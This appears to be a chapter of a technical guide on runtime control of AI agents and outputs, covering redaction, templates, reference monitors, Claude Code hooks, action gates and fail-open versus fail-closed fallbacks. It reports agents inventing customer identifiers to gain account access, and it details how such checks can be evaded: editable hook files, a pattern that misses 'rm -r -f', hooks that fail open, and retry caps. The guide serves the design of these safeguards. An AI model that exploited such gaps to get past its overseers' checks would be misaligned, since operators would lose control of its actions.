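### Editing the draft by program

A program can also let the model write freely and then change the draft. It can delete a passage, redact it (replace it with a neutral marker) or substitute approved wording. Or it can discard the model's wording and fill in a template from records.

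*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes such edits among six ways a control program can intervene while an agent is working. In the "modify" operation, the program rewrites an action the agent has proposed and continues as if the agent had proposed the new version. It can rewrite a plan, a search query, a tool's inputs or a response. In Tallam's example, an agent is about to pass a sensitive identifier to a tool, and the program replaces the identifier with a stand-in code.

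Redaction enforces rule A for every address the program can recognise. The draft to Ms Keller ends "send the confirmation to m.keller@example.com", and the program changes this to "send the confirmation to [the address on your account]" without a correction or a second attempt. Since the shop has her address on file, the program can also search for spelled-out variants of it.

Deletion needs more care, because removing a forbidden string can create another copy of it. If a program deletes "refund" from "refrefundund", the remaining letters spell "refund". The program can repeat the search until it finds no more copies, which always happens eventually because each deletion shortens the text. Replacing an address with a marker in square brackets avoids the problem, because the brackets separate the text on either side.

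Rule B is harder to enforce this way. If the program removes "£40" from "We will refund your £40 by Friday", the sentence becomes clumsy but still promises a refund. To remove the whole promise, the program would first have to detect it, and the checkers for rule B can't do that reliably.

With a template, the program does not have to recognise promises, because the shop writes the sentences in advance. The program looks up Ms Keller's order. If it finds an approved refund, it fills in "We have approved a refund of {amount}, which should reach you by {date}." If it finds none, it uses "We are sorry about your order. A colleague will look into this and write to you." No reply can promise a refund that has not been approved, provided that the database is right and the program reads it correctly.

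This takes care of much of rule B, but the model can no longer word the reply freely. Ms Keller gets the same sentences as every other customer, and they may not answer her second question. If the shop lets the model add a friendly paragraph, the model could put a promise in it, and the shop would need the unreliable checker again.

The model can still be useful without writing any of the reply. The shop could give it a list of labels, such as "damaged item", "late delivery" and "other", and use a mask to make it choose one. A program would then select the template and fill it from the records. If the model chose the wrong label, Ms Keller might get an unhelpful reply about late delivery, but would not get an unsupported promise.

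The search for addresses still has to run last, after the program fills in the template, because a customer might have registered an email address as their name.

### Small edits proposed by a model

Some repairs need new wording that no template contains. For these, the model can propose a small edit while a program controls where the edit goes and whether it stays. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes such a system for scientific papers written in LaTeX, a language that a compiler turns into a finished document.

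The model receives the paper with numbered lines and replaces one block of at most 40 lines. The program inserts the replacement and compiles the result. It searches the compiler's log for fatal errors, because the compiler often produces a document despite such errors. It also checks that every citation and every reported number appears in an approved list or an experimental log. If any check fails, the program restores the last good version.

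Yang tested the system on 24 short papers with eight planted faults each, for 192 repairs. A comparison in which scripted rewrites of a whole section changed an unrelated fact all 192 times says little about models, because Yang wrote the script to make that change. The tests in which real models proposed the edits are more informative:

| | Qwen3.7-plus, first prompt | Qwen3.7-plus, revised prompt | Kimi K2.6, revised prompt |
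|---|---|---|---|
| Edits accepted | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Fell back to rewriting a section | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Accepted edits that fixed the fault | 93.75% | 84.9% | 91.1% |

With the first prompt, all 48 of Qwen's fallbacks came from two kinds of fault. The model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the system doesn't allow. Yang added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to turn the line into a comment, which the compiler ignores, and the fallbacks stopped.

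The share of accepted edits that fixed the fault then fell, partly because Yang's strict test counts a faulty command as unfixed even inside a comment, where it does no harm. The total number of repairs rose from 135 of 192 to 163.

The revised prompt had solved Qwen's problem with the editing rules. Kimi K2.6 used that prompt from the start, but 23 of its 24 fallbacks came from a different fault, an unclosed environment (a marked block of text), which had never caused a fallback for Qwen. Each model tried each repair only once, so the exact rates are uncertain.

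No accepted edit in these tests contained a citation or number that failed the checks, regardless of how well the model followed its instructions. But the fallback is to have the model rewrite a whole section, which again risks the unrelated changes that the small edits were meant to avoid.

The checks also can't detect when an approved item is in the wrong place. In one case, Qwen replaced an invented citation with a real one from the same paper's bibliography, and the program accepted it even though the source belonged to a different claim. The shop would have the same problem if its program accepted any refund amount in its records. A model could replace an invented £40 with a genuine £25 refund from another customer's order, so the program has to look up the amount under Ms Keller's order number.

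## Blocking actions and handling exhausted attempts

If a draft email quotes the wrong refund, the shop can correct it before sending it. But if the model also has a tool that pays refunds, it might call the tool with the wrong amount. Once the bank has moved the money, the model can write a new call but can't withdraw the old one. The shop could ask the customer to return the money, but she might refuse. Other actions, such as deleting a file's only copy, can't be reversed at all.

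The check therefore has to come after the model proposes an action and before a program carries it out. These steps are always separate because a model can't act by itself. It writes a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and inputs, and the program around the model can then run or block the call.

Sending text is also an action. If a chat window displays each word as the model writes it, the user can see most of the reply before any program can check all of it.

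### Reference monitors

In computer security, a program that checks every attempt to use a protected resource is called a reference monitor. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force and set three requirements:

1. Every action passes through the monitor.
2. The programs it governs can't alter it or switch it off.
3. It is small enough for people to test and analyse fully.

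A monitor for the shop's refund tool could look up the order, read the approved amount and refuse any call that doesn't match. That takes perhaps twenty lines of code, which is short enough to verify, so the monitor can meet the third requirement. A model acting as judge can't, because nobody knows how to verify its behaviour on every input. The monitor fails the first requirement if the model it monitors can also run database commands, because that model could mark a refund as approved without calling the refund tool. It fails the second if that model can edit the monitor's code.

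A monitor that meets all three requirements gives the shop a release guarantee for actions if its rule is right. It doesn't give a completion guarantee, because refusing a bad refund doesn't produce a good one.

### Hooks in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Users can attach hooks, usually their own small programs, which Claude Code runs at fixed points. Anthropic recommends hooks for actions that must always happen, rather than leaving the choice to the model.

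Anthropic's *Hooks reference* works through an example in which the model proposes the command "rm -rf /tmp/build", which deletes a folder and everything in it:

1. Before running the command, Claude Code starts the user's "PreToolUse" hook and gives it the tool's name and the full command.
2. The hook, a short script, searches the command for "rm -rf".
3. It finds the string and returns "deny" with a reason.
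4. Claude Code cancels the call and shows the model the reason.

The reason is a correction, and the model may ignore it. The folder survives either way, because the cancellation doesn't depend on the model.

If the script finds nothing, it produces no output, and Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules to the call. A hook can also return "allow", but this doesn't override a rule that denies the call. When several hooks return different decisions, the most restrictive one applies.

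Claude Code's permission modes determine how often it asks the user before acting. A hook's denial holds in all of them, even the one that skips permission prompts. The one documented exception is that a "mod", a plugin whose code runs inside Claude Code itself, can approve a call that a hook has blocked. A mod can do this only if the computer has no managed settings, which an organisation's administrator controls, and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise plan login. In plan mode, a mod can approve a blocked call only if the call reads data without changing anything.

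How close a hook comes to being a reference monitor depends on how the user sets it up. A hook that runs only on the file-editing tools misses changes the model makes to files through shell commands. Users can limit a hook to certain commands with a pattern, but Anthropic describes this filter as best-effort and recommends permission rules for a strict ban. The example script also misses "rm -r -f", which deletes the same folder but doesn't contain the string "rm -rf".

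A project's hooks can also be tampered with, because they are in an ordinary settings file. Anyone who can edit that file, possibly including the agent, can remove a hook, and Claude Code normally picks up the change while it is running. A hook in the managed settings is safer because only someone who controls those settings can disable it.

### When the hook itself fails

A hook reports its result through an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 0 means no objection, and code 2 tells Claude Code to block the action. Most programs return 1 when something goes wrong, but Claude Code usually treats 1 as an error in the hook and runs the command anyway. It also runs the command if the script doesn't exist, prints invalid output or exceeds its time limit, which is ten minutes by default for most events. So a user who mistypes the path to a safety script gets no protection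 from it, and the only sign is an error notice in the session's transcript.

Since version 2.1.295, users can set a hook's "onFailure" option to "block". A missing script then stops every command the hook applies to, even harmless ones like listing files. The option works for scripts and for checks that run on a web server, but not for scripts that run in the background.

The point at which a hook runs also limits what it can enforce:

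| When the hook runs | Effect of a block | What the hook can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call (PreToolUse) | Cancels the call | Make the model propose a better one |
| After a tool call (PostToolUse) | Shows the model the hook's message | Undo the call |
| When the model finishes responding (Stop) | Sends the model back to work | Make the work succeed |

A Stop hook works as a rewrite loop. For example, if a hook runs a project's tests whenever the model finishes and the tests fail, the hook blocks the stop, and the reason it gives becomes the model's next instruction. If the hook blocks eight times in a row and the model makes no tool call in between, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn with a warning, though users can raise this limit. Users can't make a Stop hook block when it fails to run, because "onFailure" has no effect on Stop hooks. Blocking would only send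 the model back to work, and the model can't repair a hook that won't run.

A Stop hook therefore can't guarantee that the tests pass. If the user mainly wants to keep untested code from reaching customers, the tests belong in a PreToolUse hook on the command that publishes the code. The model may still give up with the tests failing, but that command won't run.

### Gates that raised task success

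Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking actions increased the number of tasks an agent finished in a simulated airline. The agent answered customers and changed bookings under a written policy, but its tools didn't enforce that policy. A call to cancel a non-refundable booking, for example, succeeded with no error. In 78 per cent of the failed runs the researchers examined, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

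The researchers added four gates, small pieces of code that read the database before each change and rejected forbidden ones with a reason. There was one gate each for cancellations, free baggage and the number of passengers, and the fourth blocked changes to any record the agent hadn't read. With GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, task success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. When the researchers repeated the test with 15 new runs of each task, it rose almost as much, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent.

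Blocking raises task success because a forbidden change ruins the task as well as breaking the policy. Once the agent has cancelled the wrong booking, nothing it does later can correct the database. Blocking the cancellation leaves the database intact and lets the agent try again. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24, it rose by 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

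Gates can also protect against deception. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 trials, while agents without gates did so in at most one of 16. The gate checks the booking record, so the customer's false claims don't affect it.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each rejection with a reference solution to see whether the gate had been right, and the gates differed greatly:

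| Gate | Calls rejected | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Unread record | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was wrong 95 per cent of the time, even though it was ordinary code that always gave the same answer to the same call. Removing gates one at a time from a larger set lowered success only when the cancellation gate was taken out, and that gate produced nearly all the benefit.

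A blocked agent doesn't always recover. In one task, the same gate kept blocking GPT-4o mini, which failed all five trials. Gates also didn't help in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes. The success rate there fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent, a difference that could be chance, though a bug in one gate did block some correct calls.

The newer GPT-5.2 also improved with gates, from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers ran that test only once. They wrote the gates for the same policy and tasks they used to test them. The result is good evidence that blocking can help where tools accept forbidden actions, but it doesn't reliably show how large the gain would be elsewhere.

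### The verifier tax

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, highlights one in which a safety check intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings. The review concludes that enforcement lowers this completion rate because a blocked agent looks for another unsafe route. It rates its certainty in this finding "Very Low" because the evidence comes from a single unreplicated study.

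The figures come from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, who tested two small open-weight models on an earlier version of the airline benchmark and on a simulated retailer. In the version with the most safety rules, a verifier read each proposed action together with the policy and accepted or rejected it. Their results include the same models working without a verifier:

| Model and setting | No verifier: completed | No verifier: completed safely | With verifier: completed | With verifier: completed safely |
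|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero when nothing blocked the agents, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with the verifier. These results don't support the review's conclusion that enforcement lowers safe success.

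The main violation was inventing identifiers. In one case, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address hesitated to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated system accepted this and gave it access to an account. This agent had no verifier blocking it, although the review presents such inventions as a way around blocked paths.

The figure of 94 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the table. It describes GPT-OSS-20B in the retail setting, where nearly all the tasks the model completed under the verifier still involved a violation. A check that stopped 94 per cent of forbidden calls would be unlikely to leave so many violations. The figure probably omits violations that the verifier never recognised, since Sah and colleagues base one of the model's retail recovery rates on only three safety rejections.

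The 42 per cent and the 5 per cent seem to disagree mainly because the two studies count success differently. Reddy and colleagues count a task as a success if the final database is correct, regardless of how the agent got there. Sah and colleagues' safe success also requires that no violation occurred at any point in the run. By the looser measure, Sah and colleagues' agents completed up to about 29 per cent of tasks, much like GPT-4o mini without gates.

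The checks also differed in kind. Reddy and colleagues used code that read the database, whereas Sah and colleagues used the same model that had proposed the action. A model with only the text as input can't easily distinguish an invented customer number from a real one, but code could compare each identifier with those that the customer or an earlier tool result had supplied. Sah and colleagues recommend this kind of gate but didn't test one.

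Their program also ran the agent's last proposal anyway if the verifier had rejected three in one turn. This happened in only 28 runs, one of which succeeded. The reason for rejection was the same all three times, so further attempts would probably not have helped. The extra checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

In both studies, agents often failed to recover after a block, and the models were weak by current standards. A stronger model might recover more often, but neither design's gate would force it to recover.

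### The cost of blocking too much

False rejections matter more for agents than for single replies, because one wrong block can stop a long task. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which researchers replayed recorded agent runs through a set of general-purpose monitors. The monitors flagged about 70 per cent of the attacks but also 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs. An operator who blocked harmless runs at that rate would soon switch the monitors off.

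Some designers limit how many times a gate can block an action. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which checks an agent's database changes using both code and a model that answers fixed questions. If a change fails the check, the agent gets feedback and may revise its proposal twice. Once the agent has used both revisions, the program carries out its next proposal without checking it.

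JevAct helps agents complete tasks, but it does not guarantee that forbidden changes are blocked, because an agent can get one through by proposing it three times. JevAct was also set up to catch agents that gave up too early on telephone support tasks, and all eight models tested did better on those tasks. The share that Claude Opus 5.5 solved in all three of its runs rose from 74.6 to 82.5 per cent. Results on the airline tasks were mixed.

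### What to do when attempts run out

Some common fallbacks give up the release guarantee.

| Fallback | What Ms Keller receives | Is the release guarantee kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Release the last draft with a warning | A reply that failed the check | No |
| Return nothing | Silence | Yes |
| Send a fixed refusal | A stock reply | Yes, if the stock reply obeys the rules |
| Raise an exception | Whatever the surrounding code sends | Only if that code withholds the draft |
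| Try another model | A new draft, if it passes | Yes, if the same sound checker examines it |
| Refer to a person | A later reply from staff | Only as far as the person is reliable |

A fallback can satisfy the rule and still be useless. In the example from Guardrails AI, "fix" turns "damn you!" into "you!". Another option, "filter", is for structured data and removes only the field that failed. In the shop, it might remove an invalid refund amount and leave the rest of the record. The next program must then treat the missing amount as "unknown", because reading it as zero would create a new error.

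An exception, or raised error, lets the developer's code respond differently depending on which rule the draft broke. For instance, it can send a stock reply when the draft contains an address and call a colleague when it promises a refund. But the safety of an exception depends on the code that handles it, and a program that catches every error and sends the draft anyway fails open.

According to Guardrails AI, only "noop" and "exception" work with streaming, in which the customer sees the reply as the model writes it. "Noop" releases the text even if it fails validation. An exception can stop the rest of the reply, but it can't remove the words the customer has already seen.

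DSPy used to offer two assertion commands from Singhvi and colleagues, Assert, which failed closed, and Suggest, which failed open. Since version 2.6, DSPy has replaced them with BestOfN, which makes up to *N* attempts and scores each one, and Refine, which adds feedback between attempts.

DSPy's *Output Refinement* explains that BestOfN returns the first attempt that reaches a chosen score or, if none does, the attempt with the highest score. In its example, the developer wants a one-word answer and allows three attempts. If all three are full sentences, each scores zero, and the program still returns one of them. BestOfN is therefore more like Suggest than Assert, and a developer who relied on Assert to stop bad output now has to test the returned answer and halt the program in separate code.

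Switching to another model may work when the first one has failed, particularly if the first keeps repeating the same draft. This is another attempt, so the new model's output has to pass the same gate, and the shop still needs a fallback in case it fails too.

A person can settle cases that no program can judge, such as whether "We'll make this right" promises a refund. In Claude Code, a hook can return "ask", which shows the user a permission prompt. In an unattended run, it can return "defer", which ends the turn but keeps the proposed call so that another program can collect a decision and resume later. The shop also has to decide what happens if no one answers, and for a refund the safe choice is not to issue it.

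Fixed refusals, such as those in PolicyMem, are the simplest option. But the approved wording can become false if circumstances change. For example, the shop breaks its promise that "A colleague will reply within two working days" if more messages reach the fallback than staff can answer in that time.

A stock reply may not be enough when the model has already taken some actions. Suppose it has cancelled Ms Keller's order when the gate blocks its refund call. If the run ends there, as runs did under Elkoussy and Perez's forced stops, she has neither the kettle nor a refund. The fallback should give a colleague a list of the actions already taken. Better still, the program can check the whole plan before the first step, or combine the cancellation and the refund into one operation that either happens completely or not at all.

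### Failing open or failing closed

The choice between releasing and withholding depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the rejected draft really breaks the rule, *V* the cost of releasing a violation, and *M* the cost of sending no useful answer. Releasing the draft costs *pV* on average, and withholding it costs *M*. The shop should therefore fail closed when

$$pV > M, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{M}{V}$$

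Suppose an unsupported refund promise costs the shop £40, because the shop feels bound to honour it, and sending a stock reply instead costs £3 in staff time afterwards. The shop should then withhold any draft with more than a 7.5 per cent chance (£3 ÷ £40) of breaking rule B.

We can estimate *p* from the earlier checker, which caught 19 of the 20 violations in every 100 drafts. If it also rejects 5 per cent of the 80 good drafts, it rejects 19 violations and 4 good drafts, so *p* is 19/23, or about 83 per cent. Releasing a rejected draft would then cost £33 on average, compared with £3 for withholding it. After three rejections of the same message, *p* is probably even higher, because most messages that get that far are hard ones.

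If the checker crashes, the shop knows nothing about the particular draft, so *p* is the ordinary violation rate of 20 per cent. Releasing an unchecked draft costs £8 on average, so the shop should still fail closed.

The answer changes for a trivial rule. Suppose every reply should include the order number, and leaving it out costs the shop 50p. A stock reply costs £3, so the shop should send the faulty draft and log the failure, even when the fault is certain. For the same reason, Claude Code's default suits some hooks and not others. Work should continue when a hook that tidies code layout crashes, but the command should stop when the crashed hook is one that prevents deletions.

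A better fallback lowers *M* and reduces the burden of failing closed. If the stock reply answers the most common questions or links to the order's status, fewer customers need help from a colleague.

The formula uses averages, so it can mislead when someone benefits from a violation. A customer who learns that the shop releases its third draft even if it fails the check can write messages designed to make the first two drafts fail, and a customer who can overload the checker can choose when it crashes. In both cases *p* moves towards one for the messages that cost the shop the most. The formula also gives no useful answer when *V* has no clear upper limit, as with a tool that can pay out any amount. The shop should fail closed for such a tool regardless of the average, and cap the payment in the tool itself.
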